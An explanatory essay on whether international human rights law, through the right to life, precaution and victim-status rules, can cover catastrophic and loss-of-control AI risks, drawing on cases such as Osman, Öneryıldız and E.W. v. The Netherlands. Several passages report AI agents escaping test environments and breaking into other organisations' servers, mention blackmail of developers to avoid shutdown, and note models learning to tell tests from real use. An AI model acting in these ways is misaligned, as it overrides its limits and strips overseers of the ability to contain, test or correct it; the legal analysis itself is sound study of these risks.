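# Can human rights law express catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risks?

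## How a human rights claim works, and the AI risks it would have to cover

International human rights law is the body of treaties, declarations and rulings that sets out what states owe to the people under their power. Governments wrote most of it after the Second World War to address a fairly specific kind of wrong, in which an identifiable person suffers and a state has to answer for it, as when an official tortures a prisoner or a court jails a journalist. A newer question is whether the same law can deal with dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), up to and including the death of everyone. That question came before the UN's main human rights forum in September 2026.

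On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, devoted part of his statement opening a Human Rights Council session to AI (Türk, *HRC 63*, 2026). He agreed with industry insiders that advanced systems "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He said a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chain, to agree on red lines (limits that no developer may cross). He also called for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry.

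Türk cited no particular right or treaty article in this passage. Speeches to the Council are political and aren't expected to cite legal sources, but he did name rights elsewhere in the same address, including peaceful protest and free expression. He used "human rights impacts" to mean AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and described the existential danger in terms drawn from engineering and arms control. The previous November, he had been more specific about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, listing threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, according to SpaceDaily's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025).

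A week after the speech, Türk partly filled the gap by naming the rights at stake. In an open letter, summarised in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. He added that the few states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly. The legal consequences of naming these rights are much less clear, and the difficulty is easiest to see by looking first at a claim that succeeded.

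### From treaty text to remedy

The main UN treaty on the right to life is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR. Under article 6, every human being has the right to life, the law must protect that right, and nobody may take a life "arbitrarily". Under article 2, each state that joins the treaty undertakes to respect and ensure the rights in it for everyone within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The two articles establish a rights-holder, the person who has the right, and a duty-bearer, the party that owes that person a duty, which in human rights treaties is the state.

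In April 1978 police in Bogotá raided a house where they expected to find a kidnapped former ambassador. He was not there. The officers hid inside to wait for the suspected kidnappers, and shot and killed seven people as they came in, including María Fanny Suárez de Guerrero. The police said the victims had resisted arrest, but forensic tests showed that none of them had fired a shot. Three months before the raid, the Colombian government had amended the penal code by decree to give police a defence for killings in operations against kidnapping, and a military tribunal relied on the decree to acquit the officers.

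That left an international complaint. Colombia had accepted the Optional Protocol to the ICCPR, a separate treaty that lets individuals who claim to be victims of a violation write to the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. They must normally try the courts at home first. Pedro Pablo Camargo filed the complaint on behalf of Guerrero's husband in February 1979, and the Committee gave its decision, called its "Views", in March 1982. In *Guerrero v. Colombia* (1982), the Committee found that the killing was arbitrary because the police had given no warning and no chance to surrender, which made it out of proportion to anything law enforcement required. It also found that the law itself had failed to protect the right to life, because the decree made such a killing justifiable under Colombian law.

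A finding of violation leads to a remedy. Article 2(3) of the Covenant obliges states to give anyone whose rights they violate an "effective remedy", and to enforce it once granted. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the Committee, calls this a "secondary" right in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), meaning a right to have the breach of some other right properly addressed. In Guerrero's case the Committee called on Colombia to compensate the husband and to amend the law. The amendment would protect other people from future police shootings.

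Four years passed between the raid and the Views, and Colombia took until 1996 to pass Law 288, which created a procedure for paying compensation that bodies like the Committee recommend. Despite these delays, every part of the claim was there. Guerrero was an identified victim with a known date of death, the men who shot her worked for the state, and the text of the decree was public. Colombia's duty existed before the police entered the house, but the complaint could not be made until someone had died.

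### Three duties on the same state

Lawyers usually divide what a state owes into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. To respect a right, the state must keep its own agents from violating it, as the Bogotá police did. To protect a right, the state must stop other people from violating it, so a government that ignores a known gang of killers can breach the right to life even if no official kills anyone. To fulfil a right, the state must build whatever people need to enjoy it, such as courts, inspectors and hospitals. Lawyers call the last two duties positive obligations because they require the state to act. How much human rights law can do about a catastrophe that has not happened yet depends largely on how far these obligations extend under the right to life.

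The London research institute Chatham House, in a 2023 study of AI governance, used discrimination to illustrate the first two duties, to respect and to protect. Governments must make sure that their own decisions do not discriminate, and they must also protect people against discrimination by private firms. For AI, the duty to respect covers how a government uses its own systems, in policing or welfare for instance, while the duty to protect covers what it allows companies to build and release. The duty to protect will matter most here because most frontier AI development is private. Whether companies have any direct duties is a separate and contested question.

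In June 2026 Türk's office published a study of these duties throughout an AI system's life, and observed that they had received comparatively little attention. It also recommended precaution, asking states not to use AI in high-risk settings where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists the study's examples as law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military use. The harms the study identifies are mostly discrimination, surveillance, and errors that become harder to detect as officials hand more decisions to machines. These harms are spread across groups, which already makes them hard to address in a system designed around individual complainants, and they are still very different from the risk of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

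### The treaties, and whose decisions bind

Three texts matter most for what follows. The oldest is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1948 as a "common standard of achievement". Because it is not a treaty, states took on no obligations under it, although many of its provisions have since become part of binding law. The United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (1978) describes it as the first step towards a bill of rights with legal as well as moral force. States completed that bill in 1976, when the second text, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR), came into force alongside a treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. Some 175 states now belong to the ICCPR. The third text, the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), is a regional treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe,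 with its own court in Strasbourg.

The names of the bodies are confusingly alike, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Body | What it is | Do its decisions bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states that debate, pass resolutions and appoint investigators | No |
| UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | Head of the UN's rights office, who monitors, reports and advises | No |
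| Human Rights Committee | 18 independent experts who monitor the ICCPR and decide complaints under its Optional Protocol | Not formally, though its Views and its general comments (published interpretations of a right) carry authority |
| European Court of Human Rights | Judges who hear complaints against members of the Council of Europe | Yes, on the state that loses the case |

Regional courts in the Americas and Africa also give binding judgments, against states that have accepted their jurisdiction.

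Türk's office cannot order anyone to do anything, and neither can the Council he was addressing. He also lacked the backing of some important states. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that he had won a four-year term in July despite opposition from Moscow and Washington.

In the open letter, Türk identified the United States and China as home to the companies at the forefront of AI, and treaty coverage looks weakest in those two countries. The United States joined the ICCPR in 1992 but never accepted the Optional Protocol, and it declared on joining that American courts could not apply the main articles directly. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country is a party to the European Convention, so nobody in San Francisco or Beijing could bring a complaint like Camargo's. An American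 could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can investigate, but its recommendations do not bind the United States. Britain has not accepted the Optional Protocol either, though people there can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### The four risks

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Governments take this risk more seriously than they did a year ago, largely because of an incident that became public in July 2026. Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that agents built by OpenAI escaped a supposedly controlled environment and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

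Autonomous replication is a narrower risk, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. It can make a loss of control much harder to reverse, since shutting down one copy leaves the others running. Signatories of a 2025 appeal for international red lines wanted rules against AI that can do this, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The risk is now plausible because some agents have already obtained the kind of access a copy would need. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's model Claude broke into the live infrastructure of three organisations after leaving its test environment.

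With concentration of power, the danger comes from people. One person or a small group uses AI to gain so much control over a state or an economy that nobody else can check it. The extreme form is a coup, and a milder form is a company that regulators can no longer control. Türk told the Council that "a handful of men" already have almost unlimited power over AI, and he returned to the theme in November, according to Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has also warned that the technology could change the planet's power dynamics, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

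Existential risk includes extinction, meaning the death of every human being, and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death, from which humanity could still recover. Some people who are building AI systems think extinction is possible. One Anthropic employee publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

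The four risks overlap, and one could lead to another, but they raise different legal problems. The people behind a seizure of power can be held responsible for it. The developer of an escaped system may have taken every precaution known at the time, and once the system has copied itself across several countries, it may be unclear which state could still act. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to bring a claim.

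### Five questions

Anyone who claims that a body of law covers these risks has to answer five questions. Guerrero's case illustrates a good answer to each.

1. Can the law name the harm? The Committee called it an arbitrary deprivation of life.
2. Can it say who has a claim to protection? Guerrero did, and after her death her husband could complain.
3. Can it say who owes that protection? Colombia did, through its police and its legislation.
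4. Can it create the duty before the harm occurs? Colombia had been under the duty since 1976, two years before the raid.
5. Can someone enforce it? The husband obtained a finding and a call for compensation, though no international officer could make Colombia pay.

The last answer is weaker than the others even in an ordinary case. A framework can be weaker still, with a good answer to the first question and none to the rest. The right to life has been in article 3 of the Universal Declaration since 1948. Until 1976, a person whose government had killed a relative could describe the killing as a violation of that right but had no UN treaty body to take the complaint to.

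In his letter, Türk named five rights and pointed to duty-bearers, the states that host the leading AI companies. But a High Commissioner cannot create a duty by writing a letter. Anyone who wants to rely on that "particular obligation" has to find it in a treaty the state has joined, show that it covers a future danger, and find a body with the power to hear the case.

Experts in human rights law disagree about how much it can offer. Chatham House divides AI governance into standards, processes for meeting them, and remedies for breaches, and argues that human rights law supplies a baseline for all three. Its main examples are privacy, discrimination and manipulation, which usually affect particular people, even if they don't know what the algorithm did to them. Shany is more doubtful, even about these harms. He points out that states created this law mainly to regulate states, and that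 many AI harms are so dispersed and hard to see that enforcement through individual victims is "largely ineffective". The danger that Türk described in September raises a different problem. The companies themselves have reported the escapes, so the danger is hardly hidden, but so far almost nobody has suffered harm from it that could support a complaint.

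## The right to life as a duty to prevent catastrophe

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had proposed a treaty basis for such a duty before Türk wrote his letter. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They think the duty follows from law that states have already accepted, so it requires no new treaty. If they are right, a government that leaves the danger unregulated is already in breach, even if no serious harm has occurred.

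Reduced to its premises, the argument is this:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody can say how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. Where harm could be serious or irreversible, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people against threats of any origin, including private companies and natural disasters.
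4. That obligation arises before a threat is imminent.
5. States therefore already have a duty, under the right to life, to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of extinction.

The argument depends mainly on precaution, which is supposed to extend an ordinary duty to protect life to a danger whose very existence experts dispute. The authors also bring in human rights for the practical reason that human rights bodies already take complaints, whereas someone who relied on precaution alone would struggle to find an international court with the power to hear the case.

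The argument is new, and when it was published no human rights body had considered AI as a threat to human survival. A year earlier, Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, observed that nobody had yet done in-depth research on AI and the right to life. The papers she introduced covered autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space and supply chains.

### A risk above zero

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, but a non-zero risk of extinction is not enough to create a legal duty. There is also a non-zero chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year, or that a physics experiment will go wrong in some unknown way. If every such risk created a duty, states would owe duties about almost everything, and courts have refused to go that far. The European Court of Human Rights has held that "not every claimed risk to life" obliges the authorities to act.

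The sources on precaution that Druzin and colleagues cite require more than a non-zero probability of harm. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advised that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the evidence is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues think AI meets a standard of this kind because so many leading researchers are alarmed. That is a better premise than a non-zero probability alone, and it makes the argument depend on evidence, which can get stronger or weaker over time.

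They also acknowledge how uncertain the danger is. They note that scientists agree that some risks exist, accept that others are possible but can't say how likely they are, and disagree about whether a few are threats at all. They put extinction by AI in this last group. Most of the court rulings they go on to cite concern hazards that everyone agreed were real.

### How close the danger must be

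The strictest test comes from a case about a killing in London. In 1987 a teacher named Paget-Lewis became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him presents and took the surname Osman. The school discussed its worries with the police at five meetings that spring, and the family later reported a series of attacks on their home and property. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed his father, Ali.

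In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a family argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the police had failed to protect them. The Court agreed that a state may have to protect one person from another, but it required applicants to show two things. The authorities must have known, or "ought to have known", that one or more identifiable people faced a "real and immediate risk" of being killed, and they must have failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The Court rejected the British government's stricter test, under which only gross negligence or wilful disregard would count. But it also held that the duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities.

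The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim in the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). According to a summary of the judgment, they lost because the police never knew, or had grounds to know, that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness. The judges thought it unreasonable to expect police officers to recognise that he was highly dangerous when the psychiatrist had not.

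A claim based on extinction risk would fail this test at several points. Nobody can identify the individuals at risk, since the risk is to everyone, and nobody can show that the danger is immediate. A government could also point to respected researchers who consider the danger imaginary, and argue that its officials could not be expected to know better.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the *Osman* test is a restrictive rule for policing, and that the same court has been more demanding about other dangers. They are right that the judges framed the test for crimes by third parties. In cases on hazardous activities, the court reasons from a different premise.

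The case of *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* concerned deaths at a rubbish tip on the edge of Istanbul. An expert report in May 1991 described the hazards at the Ümraniye site, where people had built a slum beside the waste. In April 1993 methane exploded there, and the landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a summary for law students. His lawyer said ventilation shafts would have been enough to prevent it.

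In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), Turkey argued before the European Court of Human Rights that it had no duty to take preventive measures without an immediate danger. It warned that, on a broad reading, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could give rise to a violation. The Court nevertheless applied the duty to protect life to "any activity, whether public or not" that may put life at stake. States must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, with rules that suit the activity and its level of risk. This duty can arise before anyone can identify the future victims, because a licensing system protects whoever is nearby.

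This case is the paper's best support from Strasbourg, and it applies directly to private AI companies. But it keeps the requirement that the risk be immediate. The judges found that the Turkish authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living near the tip, even though almost two years passed between the warning and the explosion. That loosens the test considerably, but the test still concerns a particular danger to people in a particular place.

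The danger can also be natural. Tyrnauz, a town in the Russian Caucasus, lies in the path of regular summer mudslides, and one in 1999 damaged the dam that protected it. Over the following year officials received four warnings. A state monitoring agency asked for repairs and then, if repairs were impossible, for observation posts that could raise the alarm. The district head warned of possible record casualties. The agency wrote again on 7 July 2000, and a mudslide hit the town on 18 July. Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008) reported that the official death toll was eight, though the applicants put it at 27.

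In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect people from a mudslide, which the government had called an act of God. The authorities had allocated no money to repair the mudslide defences, and the government couldn't explain why. The Court allowed states more latitude over natural hazards than over man-made dangers, a contrast it also highlighted in its review of the year's cases. The dangers of advanced AI are man-made, so a government hosting its development should expect the stricter standard.

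The two judgments establish that the origin of a threat doesn't matter much, but they offer less help when the threat is disputed. Rotting waste was known to produce methane, and the people of Tyrnauz expected mudslides every summer. Officials in both places knew how the harm would happen and roughly who would suffer it, and they had been told what to do. The Court remarked that there was "no ambiguity about the scope or the timing of the work". Experts disagree about each of these things when the threat is AI that escapes human control. The Court used broad language, but it has yet to say what a state owes when experts dispute whether the hazard exists.

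### General Comment 36

The Strasbourg judgments don't bind the United States, so the ICCPR is more relevant to the American companies. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is the fullest reading of the ICCPR's article on life. The Committee asks states to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. It adds that a state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

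This wording is more favourable to an AI claim than *Osman*. The Committee cites *Osman* in an endnote but left the requirement of an identified individual out of its general statement of the duty. It also asks states to address general conditions in society that threaten life, such as pollution, disease and traffic accidents, and to draw up contingency plans for disasters. One of the disasters it lists is a massive cyberattack that disrupts essential services, which is a plausible way for an AI system to kill people.

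Shany, who led the drafting, said during the Committee's discussions in 2016 that a state has to deal with the causes of a violation, and that stepping in at the last minute would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". Druzin and colleagues quote this to show that the Committee no longer required a threat to be imminent. In a later complaint from Torres Strait Islanders, the Committee considered harm from rising seas ten to fifteen years in the future.

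A threat can be distant and still be foreseeable, so the fourth premise holds up well under the ICCPR. The remaining difficulty is that the Committee nowhere defines "foreseeable". The Committee limits the duty to due diligence, meaning reasonable effort, and to measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on states. These limits would make no sense if "foreseeable" meant only "possible". A threat that most experts expected would plainly qualify, but one that some experts expect and others ridicule might not. The argument needs precaution to cover threats of the second kind.

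The Committee mentions precaution once, in the paragraph on the environment. It asks states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", in a list that also includes environmental impact assessments and sustainable use of resources. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this context but argue that precaution must apply to all grave and uncertain threats, because a right to life that covered only proven threats would not protect anyone in practice. Their argument is reasonable, since the Committee itself says that the right "should not be interpreted narrowly". But the drafting history is some evidence against it, because the Committee wrote two general paragraphs on foreseeable threats and could have put precaution in either.

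The paragraphs on weapons may be more useful. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human judgment, until their use has been shown to comply with the right to life. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the state would have to prove compliance before going ahead, rather than critics having to prove the danger. The paragraph covers only weapons, but it shows that the Committee was willing to apply this approach to a technology that barely existed.

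The next paragraph is about weapons of mass destruction, above all nuclear weapons, whose threat or use the Committee considers incompatible with respect for the right to life. States must stop these weapons from spreading, keep them away from private groups and guard against accidental use. In *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the law professor Roger Clark traces the passage to a general comment of 1984. There the Committee called the making and possession of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life", and noted that they might be used through "human or mechanical error or failure".

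That is the nearest precedent for a problem on this scale, because a human rights body treated a danger to all of humanity as a matter of the right to life, 39 years after anyone had last used nuclear weapons in war. The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. By 1984 people had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe. States had also negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons, and the Committee tied its demands to states' existing "international obligations". As Clark points out, it is unclear whether this phrase makes a state's duties depend on the treaties it has joined. Whatever it means, the nuclear powers object to the demand that they destroy their stockpiles, so the Committee could not get the states that mattered most to accept its reading, even with decades of treaties behind it.

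The paragraph's duty to keep biological weapons from private groups applies directly to AI. It would seem to cover the release of a model that could guide an amateur through making such a weapon. A complainant could argue this without the precautionary principle or a theory about machines escaping human control, because the argument concerns a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one and relies on a fairly conventional duty to stop proliferation.

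### Whether precaution is law

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures "to prevent environmental degradation". A year earlier, during the climate negotiations, Vanuatu's ambassador had explained that small island states could not wait for proof of global warming because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

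The parallel with AI is obvious, and the precautionary principle has spread beyond its origins. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology refer to it. The EU's courts treat it as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety, and have applied it to new products such as electronic cigarettes. On this basis, Druzin and colleagues see "relatively strong support" for precaution as a principle of international law in general.

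Their own footnotes contain much of the evidence against their argument. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a "trend" in that direction, and only in the context of the environment. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in the principle who reads it as a duty to act, concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to environmental harm. Extending it to AI is a bigger step than extending it from pollution to food safety, because states at least agreed to the food safety extension in a treaty.

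It is also unclear what precaution requires where it does apply. On the strong reading, states must act despite uncertainty. On a weaker reading, taken from the textbook writer James Crawford, precaution justifies a state's choice to regulate but doesn't oblige it to do so. The weaker reading could still help a country defend restrictions on dangerous AI models against a trade complaint. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government protecting health may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists, and the same reasoning could apply to AI. But nobody could use it to force an unwilling government to act, which is the purpose of the argument from the right to life.

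A third, more ambitious version requires anyone who wants to carry out a hazardous activity to prove first that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because developers know the most about their own systems, and they would keep products off the market until the possible harm is fully understood. They concede that the idea lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

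A few rulings connect precaution with human rights. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life against serious and irreversible damage to the environment. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold plant that used cyanide, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it faulted Romania for failing to assess the risks and inform the public. That case concerned the right to private and family life rather than the right to life, and both rulings involve pollution.

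The second premise is therefore the weakest of the four. Someone could defend a narrower version, in which precaution is part of due diligence. A careful state doesn't ignore credible warnings just because they are uncertain, and it tries to find out more. The Seabed Disputes Chamber linked precaution to due diligence in this way, and the reasoning isn't specific to the sea. The resulting duty to investigate and take sensible measures is weaker than the one proposed, but much easier to establish.

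### The cost of acting too early

Critics object to the whole approach, whatever its legal status. The American law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. He argues that the benefits of AI are large and certain, while experts don't agree that the danger exists, so governments should wait until they know more. He also asks why lawmakers should discount the lost benefits of innovation more heavily than the risks of harm, since delay can hurt people too.

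McGinnis draws on *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option.

The authors reply that Sunstein made an exception for cases like this one. For potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, he favours what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Regulators may then act on less evidence than usual and build in a large margin of safety, provided they choose the least costly way of doing so. The Rio Declaration also refers to cost-effective measures, and the authors insist that this differs from cost-benefit analysis. A government applying a cost-effectiveness test looks for the cheapest way to reach a goal, whereas under a cost-benefit test it might decide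 that the goal isn't worth reaching.

This is a good answer to anyone who cites Sunstein against AI regulation. It doesn't prove that states have a legal duty, because the Anti-Catastrophe Principle is one scholar's policy advice and isn't in any treaty. McGinnis's case for waiting also depends on whether governments would still be able to act once they knew more. The authors think humanity may get only one chance, since people might never regain control of a system that escaped. Someone who expects AI to fail in small and visible ways first will find waiting more reasonable. The escapes that companies reported in 2026 give some support to each side. They were warnings that came before any disaster, but they also showed that developers couldn't reliably contain the systems they already had.

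The reply also leaves out the lives that AI may save, for example by speeding up medical research. The Human Rights Committee counts life-threatening disease among the conditions that states must address, so heavy regulation could lead to the loss of lives that the same right protects. This probably doesn't defeat the duty to guard against catastrophe, but it does affect how much a government must do. The rule against disproportionate burdens already allows the drawbacks of regulation to be considered in deciding how much is required, and McGinnis's objection is more persuasive as a reason to limit the duty than as a reason to reject it.

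### What a government knows in December 2026

Whether any of this now binds a state that is party to the ICCPR and hosts a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems) depends on what its officials know, or would know if they were paying attention. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the Strasbourg court has consistently made a state's duty to protect people depend on this kind of knowledge.

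Druzin and colleagues relied partly on a 2022 survey of AI researchers, but governments now have much better information. In February 2026 more than 100 experts published the second International AI Safety Report, with guidance from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The experts concluded that existing systems could not yet cause a lasting loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working for long periods without human help. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

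Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic then escaped their test environments. That is far from escaping human control permanently, though it would be one of the steps. Türk gave his public warning afterwards, in September. American officials had heard the idea well before that, since a 2023 White House research plan listed existential risk from highly advanced AI among the long-term dangers.

The government knows much more about some dangers than others. It certainly knows that AI agents can leave a test environment and break into other computers, because the companies have said so. It ought to know that a similar escape could kill people, for instance by disabling a hospital network. Nobody could name the victims in advance, so a claim would be difficult to win under *Osman*, but this kind of threat seems reasonably foreseeable under General Comment 36. A state that had done nothing about it would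 struggle to defend its inaction.

Extinction is different because the government knows that serious researchers disagree about whether it is possible. The state won in *Osman*, where the only professional opinion was reassuring, and lost in the Tyrnauz case, where the experts all gave the same warning. In the rubbish tip case, which falls somewhere in between, Turkey lost even though it said that its own authorities had disputed the 1991 report. A government facing divided experts on AI can't be sure which precedent a court would follow. It would be in a much better position if it had investigated the risk itself, with its own testing and its own access to the companies' findings. In practice, "ought to know" is a duty to find out, so the law probably already requires governments to investigate even the most extreme risk.

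### What the duty would require

A court that accepted the argument in full would establish that the state must regulate AI to protect life, but not what the regulation should contain. Druzin and colleagues leave that question open and invite other researchers to work on it.

Existing law outlines what this duty could require. Following the rubbish tip case, a state might have to license frontier developers, set security rules for them and appoint an inspector who can enforce those rules. The European Court of Human Rights also requires procedures for finding faults and errors, and it particularly emphasises the public's right to information. For AI, that could mean an obligation to report escapes promptly. The authors would add criminal liability. They argue that developers who continue while knowing they can't predict what a system will do should bear more responsibility for the result,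 and that the state should investigate and prosecute them if people are hurt.

Beyond this outline, the European Court of Human Rights has consistently left the choice of means to the state, which may skip one measure and meet its duty with another. One government could require licences, another could require insurance, and a third could rely on technical standards. A complainant seeking a halt to the training of larger models would probably fail, because a court could find a milder measure reasonable.

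A breach is easiest to prove when a state has done nothing and can't explain why, as Russia couldn't in *Budayeva*. A government with a weak law is much harder to challenge. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems safely, though the authors object that it doesn't address the risk of extinction. Judges who defer to states on technical questions might well accept the Act as sufficient. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Neither decision proves a violation, since a state can protect life by other means. But a government that kept dropping safeguards would eventually have to show how else it was protecting life.

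## Who may complain about a danger that everyone shares

A court can demand that explanation only if someone brings a case, and international human rights bodies are strict about who may do so. The Optional Protocol to the ICCPR requires complainants to claim to be victims of a violation, and article 34 of the European Convention contains a similar condition. Victim status, as lawyers call it, means that something the state did or failed to do has affected the complainant personally or is about to. Guerrero's husband easily met this requirement because the police had already killed her. People who fear a catastrophe have much more difficulty, because it hasn't happened yet and would affect everyone else as well.

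An *actio popularis* is a complaint that someone brings in the general public interest without being personally affected. Neither the Human Rights Committee nor the European Court of Human Rights accepts such complaints. This rule is sensible because without it, anyone who disliked a law could ask an international body to review it, and a few judges or experts would end up deciding questions that voters normally leave to their governments. But the rule also makes widely shared dangers harder to complain about, because the more people share a danger, the harder it is for any of them to show that they are specially affected.

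### The missiles at Woensdrecht

The leading case is about nuclear weapons. In December 1979 NATO ministers decided to station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Dutch government agreed in June 1984 to take 48 of the cruise missiles, at a base near Woensdrecht, unless the United States and the Soviet Union reached an arms control agreement by November 1985. They didn't, and construction at the base began in April 1986.

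Hundreds of thousands of Dutch people had already demonstrated against the missiles, and about 20,000 joined a lawsuit. The district court held that it had no jurisdiction. The appeal court thought it was for Parliament to judge whether a treaty was lawful. The Supreme Court did consider the arguments and concluded in November 1989 that neither deploying the missiles nor their possible use would break international law. The superpowers had already signed a treaty banning the missiles in December 1987, just after construction ended, and none ever reached the Netherlands.

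Of these citizens, 6,588 then complained to the Human Rights Committee. They argued that the base had become a target as soon as work on it began, and that fallout from a single cruise missile would kill everyone across 90 square kilometres. They also quoted the Committee's 1984 general comment on nuclear weapons. The government replied that no risk had arisen because no missile had been delivered, and that the complaint was an *actio popularis*.

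In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee held that "the mere fact of large numbers of petitioners" was no obstacle to a complaint, provided that each of them was a victim. The complainants' lawyer had warned that the Covenant would otherwise be useless against large-scale violations. But the Committee then asked whether the missiles had violated the complainants' right to life, or were about to, in a way that was "specific to each of them". It decided against the complainants and gave almost no reasons.

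The result can't be explained only by the fact that the missiles never came, because the citizens had also complained about nuclear weapons that they said were already in the country, including artillery and weapons for F-16 aircraft. The Committee accepted that this deployment was continuing and gave the same answer about it. A Dutch resident could therefore live near nuclear weapons for years without becoming a victim in the legal sense. The Committee also remarked that the complaints procedure was not designed for "public debate over matters of public policy", such as disarmament.

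### Three more attempts

In June 1995 President Chirac announced underground nuclear tests at two atolls in the South Pacific. Three residents of Tahiti complained to the Committee and asked it to seek a delay until an independent commission had found the tests safe. The Committee twice declined to request one. France carried out six tests, and the Committee did not rule until July 1996, after the programme had ended.

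In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), one of the three complainants had withdrawn and the other two lost because they lacked victim status. The Committee asked whether they faced a "real threat" of a violation, which was slightly softer wording than before, but they still failed the test. They mainly feared cancers that might take 10 to 30 years to appear. They also argued that the explosions were cracking the atolls and could cause a catastrophic accident. The Committee replied that this claim was "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and that it could not check it. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Strasbourg court, had rejected a nearly identical complaint. European Sources Online reported that the Commission wanted more than "mere suspicion or conjecture".

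Scientific disagreement counted against the people who feared the accident, before anyone had considered whether France had been careful enough. The precautionary principle would suggest the opposite. A complaint about losing control of AI would face the same problem, since experts disagree at least as much about that risk.

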